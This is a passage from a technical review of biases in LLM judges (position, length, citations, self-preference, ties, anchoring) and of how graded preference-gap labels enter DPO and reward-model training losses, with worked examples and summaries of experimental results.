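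A small model that had been the worst judge overtook the whole panel after training on the preferences. It had the advantage of learning from the same group of annotators whose answers it then predicted. Each comparison has only one human answer to each question, so nobody knows how well a second person would have predicted those answers.

### Order of presentation

Many judges favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. In *LLMAdBench*, swapping the two versions changed the judges' underlying verdict 31.4% of the time on average, and 24.4% of the time for the most stable judge, Grok 4.1. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared three judges on summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of those it chose the second summary both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in only 142 comparisons, with a much weaker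 lean towards the second summary.

Stronger judges are usually less sensitive to order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that swapping the two responses changed 32% of a very small Qwen model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of several MiniMax models' verdicts.

The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the two results. This removes the error in direction between equally good responses, but it also shrinks the gap. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, model the preference for a position as a constant added to the quality difference:

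P(first response wins) = sigmoid(gap + position effect)

Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, which makes the position effect 2.2. Averaging its probabilities over both orders gives these results.

| True gap | Better response shown first | Better response shown second | Average | Gap implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 23% | 60% | 0.39 |
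| 3 | 99% | 69% | 84% | 1.68 |

For small gaps, the shrinkage factor is about 1 − D², where D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good responses than the second. Here D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the factor is 0.36. Larger gaps shrink less, so a true gap three times as large as another looks 4.3 times as large. The labels still identify the better response in every pair, but their sizes are not proportional to the true gaps.

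Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on 15 judges by estimating each judge's position effect on one set of prompts and its sensitivity to quality on another. The observed shrinkage closely followed the formula, with a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. Averaging over both orders left Llama 4 Scout with 54% of its corrected sensitivity and Gemma 3n with 71%.

Their remedy is to estimate a position effect for each judge together with the scores, and *DIAL* (2026) takes a similar approach. Estimating this effect requires records of which response came first. Both methods score models across many comparisons and do not give a separate gap for each pair. If the judge's token probabilities are available, a simpler option under the same model is to average the log-odds instead of the probabilities. For the first pair in the table, the log-odds are 3.2 and −1.2, which average to the true gap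 of 1. No correction can recover useful gaps from a judge like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which chose the first response in over 99% of swapped comparisons.

Order can also affect the scores of single responses. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that some judges favour the score option listed first in the instructions and others the one listed last. Shuffling the options a few times reduces the error for most models. If both responses are scored with the same list, part of the error should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The pairwise tests above all record only which response was chosen, so they don't show whether swapping the responses changes a verdict of "much better" or a stated magnitude of 0.8.

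### Length, formatting and citations

Longer answers are often more complete, so a judge that uses length as a shortcut can be right fairly often, but it goes wrong when the extra text adds nothing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested this by padding responses with the same harmless text. The measured bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, so this bias also fell with capability but did not disappear.

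Judges also rely on length when they grade style. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of a response's verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. These ratings are on a graded scale, but they measure verbosity, not quality.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (August 2026) separates length from another visible feature, the citations in answers to scientific questions. Hou, Daumé and colleagues analysed 12,249 comparisons by researchers and had four open models judge the same pairs in both orders. Their regression estimates how much a response's chance of winning changes when it exceeds the other response by one standard deviation on one feature, with the other features held fixed.

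| Feature | People | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 points | +5.2 to +7.5 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points | Skywork −12.8, Llama −2.1, Gemma and Qwen not significant |
| Greater length | −1.2 points, not significant | Strongly positive for Gemma and Qwen, negligible for Skywork |

All four judges rewarded varied sources more than people did, although only the people could open the sources. The judges disagreed with one another about the number of citations, so their preference on number is partly specific to each model, and a varied panel might dilute it. In a second dataset of 169 comparisons, people again preferred more varied but fewer citations.

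Telling the judges not to favour length had little effect, and at least 97% of their verdicts stayed the same. A statistical correction, such as the length term that Liu and colleagues include, does more, but someone must decide how much length should count. Setting its effect to zero would also remove credit for the useful content in a longer answer. If people in the target group value some extra length, the correction should match their preference. Judges can also give formatting too little weight, as with figures, which *DSArena* users favoured more strongly than the judges did.

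Hou and colleagues measure only which response wins. A change in the chance of winning shows that a feature can reverse close verdicts, but not whether a judge also rates the difference as larger.

### Preference for a judge's own text and for related models

A judge may prefer text that resembles its own, possibly because it assigns such text a higher probability. This can distort gap labels because the judge often grades its own responses or those of related models. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 models that generated responses. If it favoured its own style, the gaps would be too large in pairs its response won, and it would have won some pairs it should have lost.

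Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw lead for its own outputs, but that nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. It found no remaining self-preference after controlling for quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good outputs from bad ones. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a model that got a question wrong will often fail to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. The paper therefore counts self-preference only where a judge favours its own inferior answer more than an equally poor one from a comparable model.

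Judges sometimes favor their own answers even after controlling for quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, had eight judges score the same answers, including their own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges' rankings would imply. The study also measured the bias in rubric points and in how often a judge's own answer won. The three measures diverged, so a judge can show a modest bias in points and a large one in wins, or the reverse. This study is the clearest case in which researchers have measured both the size and direction of the bias.

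Judges may favour responses from other models in their own family, so the simple remedy of removing self-judgments may leave some bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) excludes self-judgments and tests for a preference within model families, adjusting for quality. It also records how probable each response is under the judge's model, to see how much of the preference this familiarity accounts for.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) defines preference leakage as the inflation of a student model's evaluation score because the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. The same could happen with gap labels. If GPT-4 both supplies the labels and grades the finished student, as it did for Zephyr, the student may score well because it learned GPT-4's preferences, including its mistakes.

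Leakage doesn't change the original gap labels, but it can hide their errors. Much of the score inflation may cancel out if every student in a comparison learned from the same teacher, but it could reverse the ranking if only one did. A judge from an unrelated model family reduces the risk, although Kohli's results suggest that its errors will still overlap with the teacher's. Human evaluation is a more independent check.

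### Ties

A judge that avoids ties reports a gap between two equally good responses, and even a slight position or length bias can then decide which one it labels as better. If the judge labels ties too often, it records real gaps as zero.

The same judge can rarely call ties on one question and usually call them on another. For overall preference in *LLMAdBench*, no judge called a tie more than 4.4% of the time, although the prompt told them to choose one when the difference was minor or unclear. When asked which version better preserved the usefulness of the answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro called a tie in 91% of the unlabelled comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 3%. Across all six questions, GPT-5.4 called a tie in fewer than 4% of the cases where people did.

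With training on human preferences, Qwen3-8B recovered 53% of ties for unlabelled advertisements, up from 22%. The best untrained judge recovered 38%. For labelled advertisements, the trained model recovered 20.5%, less than Llama 4 Maverick's 28.4%, so even direct training did not solve the problem.

The statistical model that Ai and colleagues used includes a number, v, for each rater's general willingness to call ties. Without an order effect, two responses of equal strength tie with this probability:

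P(tie) = v / (2 + v)

Half of such pairs tie when v = 2, and about 5% do when v = 0.1. Estimating v separately for each judge prevents a high tie rate from being mistaken for a lack of quality differences. This corrects averages over many comparisons, but it cannot identify which individual verdicts should have been ties.

Some ties come from coarse scoring. The judge that Landesberg tested used only about 20 values between 0 and 100, so 67% of pairs tied, although it could often pick the better response in a direct comparison. Landesberg did not test whether the judge could estimate the size of those small gaps.

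### Being told which response won

A judge that sees an earlier verdict tends to move towards it, a bias called anchoring. This is a particular concern for SP2DPO, whose teachers see which response won before they rate the gap.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note giving a previous score. The previous scores were random numbers below 4. The note lowered the average score for seven of the eight models, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Part of the effect may come from the rest of the note, which described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number.

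In one test with GPT-4.1, the presence of the note affected the score much more than the number in it did. If both responses in a pair had such a note, most of the shift would probably cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If only one did, the gap would be wrong by up to the full shift, which is enough to reverse the order of two responses with close scores.

Labels can anchor a judge too. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify commercial messages that people had already labelled. Without seeing any label, it classified 167 of 219 correctly. When it was shown a wrong label, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167, or 10.2%. On a separate set of messages that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when it saw it.

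*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tests a setup closer to preference pairs. Judges compared two summaries from the same language model, one labelled as written by a language model and the other as written by a traditional system. With a basic prompt, the labels moved between 29% and 51% of verdicts towards the favoured label, and none towards a tie. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning made the effect larger for every model.

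Warning the model to disregard earlier results works inconsistently. It removed the average loss of accuracy on the messages, but it did not reduce the shift in numerical scores on the one text that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested. Step-by-step reasoning increased that shift from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Hiding the earlier verdict is still the safest remedy.

Both studies show that a label can change a judge's verdict, but neither had the judge rate how large the difference between two responses was. When the prompt already states the winner, as in SP2DPO, anchoring can only affect the judge's confidence and its estimate of the size of the gap, and nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

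### Calibrating a whole panel

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, May 2026) argues that keeping only the best judge can be a mistake when the goal is an accurate probability, although the results on shared errors might suggest doing so. With some labelled pairs, a developer can learn how much to trust each judge, and even a judge that is usually wrong becomes useful.

If a judge is right with probability p, its vote gets the weight log(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 1.39 for a judge that is right 80% of the time, 0.85 for one that is right 70% of the time, and −0.85 for one that is right 30% of the time. If the 80% judge chooses A and the other two choose B, a majority vote picks B. But the weights of the two votes for B cancel, so the weighted total is 1.39 in favour of A, which corresponds to an 80% probability that A is the right choice.

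This calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the right answer is known, and its result is overconfident when they aren't. Li therefore fits a further correction that maps the panel's probabilities to how often they turn out to be right. On four benchmarks with panels of 38 to 174 judges and reward models, the full panel had a lower log loss than the five most accurate members. The difference was larger on RewardBench 2 (0.006 against 0.013) than on JudgeBench (0.016 against 0.019).

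These losses are surprisingly low. A log loss of 0.016 means the panel typically gave the right response a probability of about 98%, whereas 50 open judges in a separate study averaged barely above 50% accuracy on the same benchmark. Li's panel may contain much stronger judges, but the size of the benefit needs to be confirmed on other data.

Li and Kohli measure different things. Li finds that dropping weak judges can improve accuracy before calibration, even when it makes the calibrated probabilities worse. Kohli finds that weighting judges by accuracy recovers at most 11% of what the majority vote loses to correlated errors, even with access to the right answers. A panel can therefore give better probabilities without picking the correct winner much more often.

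Calibration also requires human labels from the same kind of data, and Li used half of each benchmark for this. Calibration corrects the probability that the direction of the preference is right, not the size of the gap.

### Reading preferences from a judge's activations

A judge may have the information needed for a better verdict even when its answer is wrong. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on 50 open judges in *Opening LLM Judges* (September 2026), using the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the more attractive response is deliberately the worse one. Averaged over both response orders, the judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small probe was trained on human labels to predict the better response from the judges' internal activations, and it was right 84.6% of the time.

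Much of that gain could come from the probe learning to choose the shorter response, which is right about 80% of the time on this benchmark. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and other surface features from the activations, accuracy fell to 68.6%, still well above the 50.7% of a control with shuffled labels. The activations therefore contain some useful information beyond these features, though less than the headline figure suggests.

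The benefit of a probe depends on the data. A simpler probe beat verdicts averaged over both orders by 30 points on adversarial LLMBar and 16 on RewardBench 2, but by only 1 on Chatbot Arena, and it did 2 points worse on HH-RLHF. The gains over ordinary verdicts were largest where response length alone predicted the human labels well (a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight benchmarks). Before fitting a probe, a developer can check how well length predicts the human labels in a small sample.

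Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the judge's activations directly. Switching off a few components reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when the components were chosen at random. Removing the internal direction associated with length eliminated the judge's preference for longer answers but did not improve its agreement with people.

The probe can also label training data. Mukherjee and Sitaram used DPO to train small student models on the same pairs, labelled by a judge, the probe or humans. On LLMBar, a student with 1.5 billion parameters was right on 46.3% of held-out pairs after training on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% with the probe's labels and 82.5% with human labels. The test had only 80 pairs, and the shorter response was usually better in these too, so the student may partly have learned to prefer short answers. On RewardBench 2, the probe's advantage was 1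 to 3 points.

All of these tests concern which response is better. When judges scored one response at a time on two other human-rated datasets, scores read from their activations tracked the human scores no better than the scores the judges gave. A developer who computes gaps by subtracting separate scores therefore has little reason to expect reading activations to help.

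## How a gap label enters the training loss

A developer can use a gap label to drop pairs, weight them, add a margin, soften the training target or set a separate beta for each pair. The label represents a different quantity in each option, so the same "much better" label can make the student keep widening its preference for a long time or stop early, depending on the option.

In the formulas below, d is the preferred response's lead over the dispreferred one. In a reward model, d is the difference between the two scores. In DPO, it is beta × g, where g is the log-ratio gap. The ordinary loss is −log sigmoid(d) in both cases, so every formula except the one with a per-pair beta works for both.

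### Five uses of one label

Filtering removes the pairs whose label is below a cut-off and leaves the loss unchanged for the rest. It needs only the order of the labels, and it assumes that close pairs teach little or mislead. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on UltraFeedback with Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. DPO on all the pairs scored 7.40 on MT-Bench. Dropping the 6% of pairs with tied scores gave 6.93, and keeping only the 35% with a gap of more than 2 points gave 7.07. Some of this is probably variation between runs, since there is no obvious reason why removing a few ties would do more harm than removing two thirds of the data. Filtering was more useful on noisy votes from Reddit.

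Weighting multiplies the loss by a number, w:

loss = −w × log sigmoid(d)

Wang and colleagues, who applied this to the human strength labels in HelpSteer2-Preference, point out that it works like repeated sampling, since a pair with weight 3 has the same effect as three copies of a pair with weight 1. The label therefore represents how important a pair is, and the ratios between labels matter. The weight doesn't set how large the lead should become, because the loss keeps falling as d grows for any w.

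A margin, m, goes inside the sigmoid:

loss = −log sigmoid(d − m)

Meta used this loss for Llama 2's reward model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of margins Meta tried was 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) added the margin to DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* and called the result ODPO. They calculate the probability that the preferred response still leads by more than m after random noise is added to both rewards. With the noise that underlies the Bradley-Terry model, this probability is sigmoid(d − m). The label therefore has to be in the same units as the reward difference d, and a grade of 3 or a difference of 3 rating points is not.

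A soft target replaces the certainty that the preferred response wins with a probability, p:

loss = −p × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(−d)

Kim and colleagues' method, MMPO, sets p = sigmoid(gamma × quality gap), where gamma is a constant tuned on held-out data. The loss is lowest when d equals gamma × quality gap, so each pair has a finite target, and training reduces d if the student overshoots it. Other developers have assigned fixed probabilities, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, to verbal grades. The label here is a preference probability or something the developer is willing to convert into one.

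Lastly, He and colleagues give each pair its own beta:

loss = −log sigmoid(pair's beta × g)

They treat the label as a measure of how strongly training should enforce the preference.

Suppose a judge calls the preferred response in a pair "much better", the top grade of 3. The ordinary beta is 0.1 and the log-ratio gap has reached 10, so the lead is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The developer could keep the pair, give it a weight of 3, give it a margin of 3, set its target to sigmoid(3) = 0.953, or raise its beta to 0.3, the top of SP2DPO's range. The multiplier in the table shows how strongly a training step pushes the two responses apart.

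| Use of the label | Loss at gap 10 | Multiplier at gap 0 | Multiplier at gap 10 | Multiplier at gap 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (pair kept) | 0.313 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Weight of 3 | 0.940 | 0.150 | 0.081 | 0.014 |
| Margin of 3 | 2.127 | 0.095 | 0.088 | 0.050 |
| Target of 0.953 | 0.361 | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Beta of 0.3 | 0.049 | 0.150 | 0.014 | 0.00004 |

The weight and the higher beta both triple the initial push. By a gap of 10, the weighted pair still gets three times the ordinary push, while the high-beta pair gets about half the ordinary push. The margin's push starts lower than either but hardly weakens. At a gap of 30, it is ten times the push of the ordinary loss, and the soft target no longer gives any push.

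A cut-off might remove a pair graded "slightly better". The weight and margin for that pair would both be 1. With the same gamma of 1, the soft target would be 0.73, which the student reaches at a gap of 10. Only the soft target can represent a tie properly, because a quality gap of zero gives a p of 0.5, and training then moves the student back towards its starting preference between the two responses.

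### Logarithmic offsets and soft targets in practice

Amini and colleagues do not use the raw score difference as their margin. In their main experiments, the margin is its natural logarithm, which is zero for a difference of 1 and negative below that. The preferred response is then allowed to trail. If s is the score difference, the multiplier becomes:

beta × s / (s + e^d)

At the start of training, when d is 0, the fraction is 0.09 for a score difference of 0.1, 0.5 for a difference of 1, and 0.75 for a difference of 3. A log-scaled margin therefore acts much like a weight early in training, and it nearly filters out the closest pairs.

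In one experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using scores from a sentiment classifier. Reviews classified as negative scored below 0.5 and those classified as positive scored above 1.5, so with the logarithm, two reviews with the same sentiment always got a negative margin. Models trained this way reached a reward of about 0.8 with a drift of 0.4 from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With the raw difference as the margin, the same reward came with a drift of about 1. That fits the table, in which a positive margin keeps updating the student long after it ranks the pair correctly.

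On summaries, ODPO's advantage over DPO was small. GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summaries 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five settings of sampling randomness. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Kim and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that the individual targets matter in MMPO, and not just their softness. Their Gemma model scored 7.53 on MT-Bench with MMPO, 7.40 with DPO, and 7.12 when they instead lowered every target by the same amount, 0.1 or 0.2. On the Reddit votes, DPO lowered the model's score from 6.84 before preference training to 6.49, while MMPO raised it to 7.23. In the third pass over UltraFeedback, DPO's leads on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score dropped, while MMPO's leads stayed moderate and its score rose.

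Kim and colleagues compute MMPO's probabilities from quality scores, not from the shares of any real population, so the paracetamol pair with one wrong digit would get a target close to 1. If the developer instead took the target from lay raters who split 55 to 45, training would stop at a log-ratio gap of 2. The formula is the same, but only the target computed from quality scores teaches the student that the error is serious.

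### Plain, margin and scaled losses on the same data

HelpSteer2-Preference made it possible to compare the losses on the same pairs. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B with three losses: the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, a version with a margin equal to the human strength label (1, 2 or 3), and a version multiplied by that label, which they call Scaled Bradley-Terry. They use worked examples to argue for the scaled version, and four of these appear below. The last two columns, added here, give the size of the loss gradient with respect to the difference in reward between the preferred and dispreferred responses.

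| Lead | Strength | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Margin push | Scaled push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.313 | 4.018 | 3.940 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

In the second row, the model already prefers the right response, yet the margin loss is 2.127. Wang and colleagues worry that such a high loss could lead the model away from correct predictions. But the model changes according to the gradient, which is almost the same size for the two losses here (0.88 against 0.81). Both gradients also strengthen the model's preference for the right response, so any harm would have to come from the effect on other pairs.

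The larger difference is in the last row, where the model strongly prefers the wrong response. With a margin, the magnitude of the gradient with respect to the reward difference never exceeds 1, while a weight of 3 brings it close to 3. Compared with the margin, scaled Bradley-Terry therefore directs more of the training signal to serious mistakes and less to pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

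Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench. They also repeated the comparison starting from a model they had first trained to predict helpfulness scores. This model was 93.0% accurate before any preference training.

| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness model | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

Scaled Bradley-Terry did best both times, but its lead was only 0.7 to 1.2 points, and Wang and colleagues used RewardBench to select the models they compared, testing four saved versions from each run and reporting the best. The ranking also varied by category. Among the models trained from Llama, the margin model was the most accurate on safety (94.6%) and the least accurate on hard chat questions (78.5%).

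The three versions of DPO were practically tied on AlpacaEval 2.0, scoring 40.4% with the plain loss, 41.1% with the margin and 41.0% with the weight, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. The settings may have limited the margin's effect. Its best run used a beta of 0.001, so even a log-ratio gap of 100 becomes only 0.1 once multiplied by beta. With values this small, the gradient with respect to the gap barely changes during training. It stays at about sigmoid(1) = 0.73 times beta for the weakest grade and sigmoid(3) = 0.95 times beta for the strongest. The margin therefore acted like a weight that favoured "much better" pairs over "slightly better" ones by a factor of only 1.3.

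### Learning the thresholds from data

All these methods require someone to decide what number "much better" stands for. In March 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues proposed estimating the numbers from the labels instead, using a standard statistical method called ordinal regression. It places thresholds along the scale of possible leads and assumes that annotators perceive the lead with some random error. The grade they give depends on which two thresholds the perceived lead falls between.

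Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 for "slightly better", 1.5 for "better" and 3 for "much better", with matching negative ones for the other response and a tie in the middle. The probability of a grade is the difference between two sigmoids:

P("better") = sigmoid(d − 1.5) − sigmoid(d − 3)

With a lead of 1, the annotator would choose "much better" 12% of the time, "better" 26% and "slightly better" 24%. The remaining 38% of answers would be ties or favour the other response. The loss is the negative log of the probability of the grade the annotator gave. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model.

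The top grade has no upper threshold, so its loss is −log sigmoid(d − 3). This is the margin loss with a margin of 3, and at a lead of 1 it is again 2.127. The two losses differ for the lower grades, where Llama 2's margins set only a minimum lead. The threshold-based loss for a "slightly better" pair is lowest at a lead of 1, halfway between its thresholds, so training reduces any larger lead.

The thresholds are multiples of the annotators' error, which is modeled as the same for every prompt, so they still don't measure quality in fixed units. Once a model grades every training pair correctly, scaling up all its scores and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss further, so Afsharrad and colleagues penalize large thresholds to keep the scale from growing.

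They compared their method with a margin, a weight and fixed soft targets on 12 combinations of three models (7 to 8 billion parameters), two NVIDIA datasets and two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in 7 combinations, a hand-set method was best in 4, and a variant of ordinal regression was best in 1. The weight beat the margin in 7 combinations and lost in 5, which makes NVIDIA's result in favour of the weight look less general.

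Ordinal regression should do best when it predicts the grades themselves. On 448 test pairs, it gave the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The other reward models, to which Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds after training, were exactly right 11% to 16% of the time and within one grade 37% to 49% of the time. These models are weak baselines, because always answering "tie" would beat them if the test pairs resemble the full HelpSteer2-Preference data. In that data, 22% of pairs are ties and another 33% have a slight preference, so "tie" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one grade 55% of the time. Ordinal regression would also beat that constant answer, but by much less than it beats the fitted models.

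In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted the labels by one grade in varying shares of the training pairs, up to all of them. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% with the original labels. They attribute this to thresholds that adapt to a systematic shift, but it could also mean that picking the better response doesn't depend much on the exact grade.

### What a high beta does

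A per-pair beta is harder to interpret than a weight because beta appears twice in the multiplier:

beta × sigmoid(−beta × g)

The first beta scales the push, and the second makes it fade sooner as the log-ratio gap grows. The table compares the two ends of SP2DPO's range with the usual setting and with a margin.

| Log-ratio gap | Beta 0.03 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.3 | Beta 0.1, margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
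| −20 | 0.019 | 0.088 | 0.299 | 0.099 |
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.095 |
| 10.4 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.088 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.0007 | 0.073 |
| 40 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 0.027 |

At the start of training, a beta of 0.3 gives a gradient ten times larger than a beta of 0.03. The two gradients are equal near a gap of 10.4, and at a gap of 20 the lower beta's gradient is about 14 times larger. He et al. use this changing ratio to prove that fixed loss weights cannot reproduce the effect of setting beta separately for each pair.

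Suppose, for simplicity, that each training step widens a pair's gap in proportion to its multiplier, and that pairs do not affect one another. When the pair with a beta of 0.3 reached a gap of 10, the pair with a beta of 0.03 would be at 3.6. The two gaps would be equal at about 15.4. When the low-beta pair reached 40, the high-beta pair would be at 19.5. Which pair ends up with the larger gap therefore depends on when training stops.

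A low beta has an advantage late in training because beta sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If 95% of raters prefer a response, its reward should lead by 2.9, which corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 9.8 when beta is 0.3 and 98 when beta is 0.03. He and colleagues write that a low beta gives "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution". This is true of the first updates, but a lower beta eventually lets the model move further from the reference.

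### Should clear pairs get more training?

SP2DPO gives a high beta to pairs with a large and reliable gap because He and colleagues want safety and factual errors to shape the student more than style does. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, also associates clear pairs with a high beta, but regards a high beta as conservative and wants these pairs to have less influence, so that the student doesn't become overconfident about preferences it has already learned. Rho would give close pairs the equivalent of a low, "aggressive" beta.

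This view comes from beta-DPO, a 2024 method by Junkang Wu and colleagues that changes beta from one training batch to the next. As Rho describes it, the formula is:

batch beta = base beta × (1 + k × (average log-ratio gap in the batch − threshold))

With a base beta of 0.1, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 2, a batch with an average gap of 6 gets a beta of 0.3. A batch with an average gap of −1 gets a beta of −0.05, and a negative beta trains the student to prefer the dispreferred responses. Rho's method, MADPO, avoids this by keeping beta fixed and weighting each pair separately.

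MADPO first trains an ordinary reward model on the pairs. Let h be that model's lead for the response marked as preferred. It is negative if the reward model disagrees with the label. The pair's weight in the DPO loss is:

w = sigmoid(c × h) / sigmoid(h)

The coefficient c is above 1 for close pairs, below 1 for clear ones, and equal to 1 at a threshold the developer sets. If the reward model disagrees with the label by at least the threshold, w is fixed at 1, because the formula could otherwise produce enormous weights.

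A close pair with h = 1 and c = 4 has a weight of 1.34. If the dataset had marked the other response as preferred, h would be −1 and the weight only 0.07. The step Rho calls amplification therefore raises the influence of labels that match the reward model's ranking by about a third and nearly removes the influence of labels that contradict it. If 73% of votes favour one response, as h = 1 implies, that response's weighted share is 98%, and its target lead rises from 1 to 4.

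The method affects clear pairs much less than its description suggests. With h = 8 and c = 0.5, the weight is 0.98. Even with c = 0, the weight is 0.5, the minimum for any pair whose label the reward model agrees with. In the first example, the target lead is h + log w, or 7.98. Rho's general result would give c × h, or 4, but the fixed weight for strong disagreement changes the calculation. Damping can lower a clear pair's target by at most log 2, about 0.7.

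MADPO's damping acts differently from a high beta both early and late in training. Tripling beta triples the initial gradient and cuts the final log-ratio gap by two thirds, whereas MADPO's damping reduces the initial gradient by at most half and hardly changes the final gap.

Rho's experiments also give little support to the idea that damping is the main benefit. They used Qwen2.5 7B to summarize Reddit posts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The table gives each method's net win rate (wins minus losses) against the model before preference training.

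| Method | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 42.0% to 44.9% |
| Damping of clear pairs only | 48.3% to 52.4% |
| Amplification of close pairs only | 80.0% to 83.0% |

Adding damping to amplification improved results by 5.2 points when the model always chose its most probable next word, but gave no consistent gain otherwise. So nearly all the improvement came from the close pairs, which SP2DPO trains on most gently.

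This gain may not have come from learning subtle preferences, because the amplified version also discounts close pairs whose labels conflict with the reward model, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Training a student with only the discounts would show how much of the gain comes from cleaning up labels. The summarization task may also favor amplification. If 60% of readers prefer a certain kind of summary, a student that always writes that kind will win more comparisons than one that writes it 60% of the time. This helps on a benchmark, but it turns a mild majority preference into something the student always does.

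The reasoning of He and colleagues works best when the student has ranked a clear pair wrongly. At a log-ratio gap of −20, a beta of 0.3 pushes about 15 times harder than a beta of 0.03, and it keeps pushing hard until the order is right. The reasoning works less well for doubtful labels, which SP2DPO gives a low beta as a precaution. A low beta makes the push weak but lasting, so in a long run the student could end up with a larger log-ratio gap on a mislabelled pair than on a clear one. With a small loss weight and an ordinary beta, the push would start weak and also fade as the gap grew.

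The methods also disagree partly because they define a clear preference differently. SP2DPO's teacher rates the size and reliability of a difference, while MADPO's reward model learns how consistently raters choose one response. If lay raters labelled the two pairs with a single changed character, the paracetamol pair would have a small lead in the reward model and the typo pair a larger one. MADPO would then give relatively more weight to the paracetamol pair than to the typo pair, provided the reward model scored the correct dose higher. SP2DPO's high beta would also favour the paracetamol pair, at least early in training. The two methods conflict on pairs where one response is much better and raters reliably prefer it.

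## Whether gap labels produce better models

A student model trained with gap labels can improve for reasons unrelated to the labels' accuracy. The labels may lead the developer to drop weak pairs or pick better chosen responses, and each labelling scheme gives the developer more versions to try. Crediting the labels themselves requires a comparison run with the same pairs, the same chosen responses and as much tuning, which few experiments include.

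### SP2DPO on four students

He et al. trained four small instruction-tuned models on their 59,960 labelled UltraFeedback pairs, with one pass over the data per run. They tested these models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a fixed set of reference answers. They treated the length-controlled win rate as the main result.

For ordinary DPO, they tried betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and kept the best. They trained many more labelled versions (16 each for Gemma and Llama, 13 for Qwen and 9 for Mistral), varying the teacher, the prompt and how the labels were combined. The default ensemble combines all nine labels for each pair. As a control, they trained students with a random beta between 0.03 and 0.3 for each pair.

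| Length-controlled win rate (%) | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 38.96 | 4.81 | 30.65 | 13.68 |
| Random betas | 39.35 | 6.02 | 32.02 | Not run |
| DPO with beta 0.1 | 40.59 | 7.45 | 34.80 | 31.26 |
| DPO, best of three betas | 41.08 | 7.45 | 34.80 | 32.57 |
| Labels, default ensemble | 41.02 | 6.82 | 34.19 | Not run |
| Labels, average of all versions | 41.08 | 6.60 | 32.69 | 28.64 |
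| Labels, best version | 42.15 | 7.55 | 34.19 | 31.23 |

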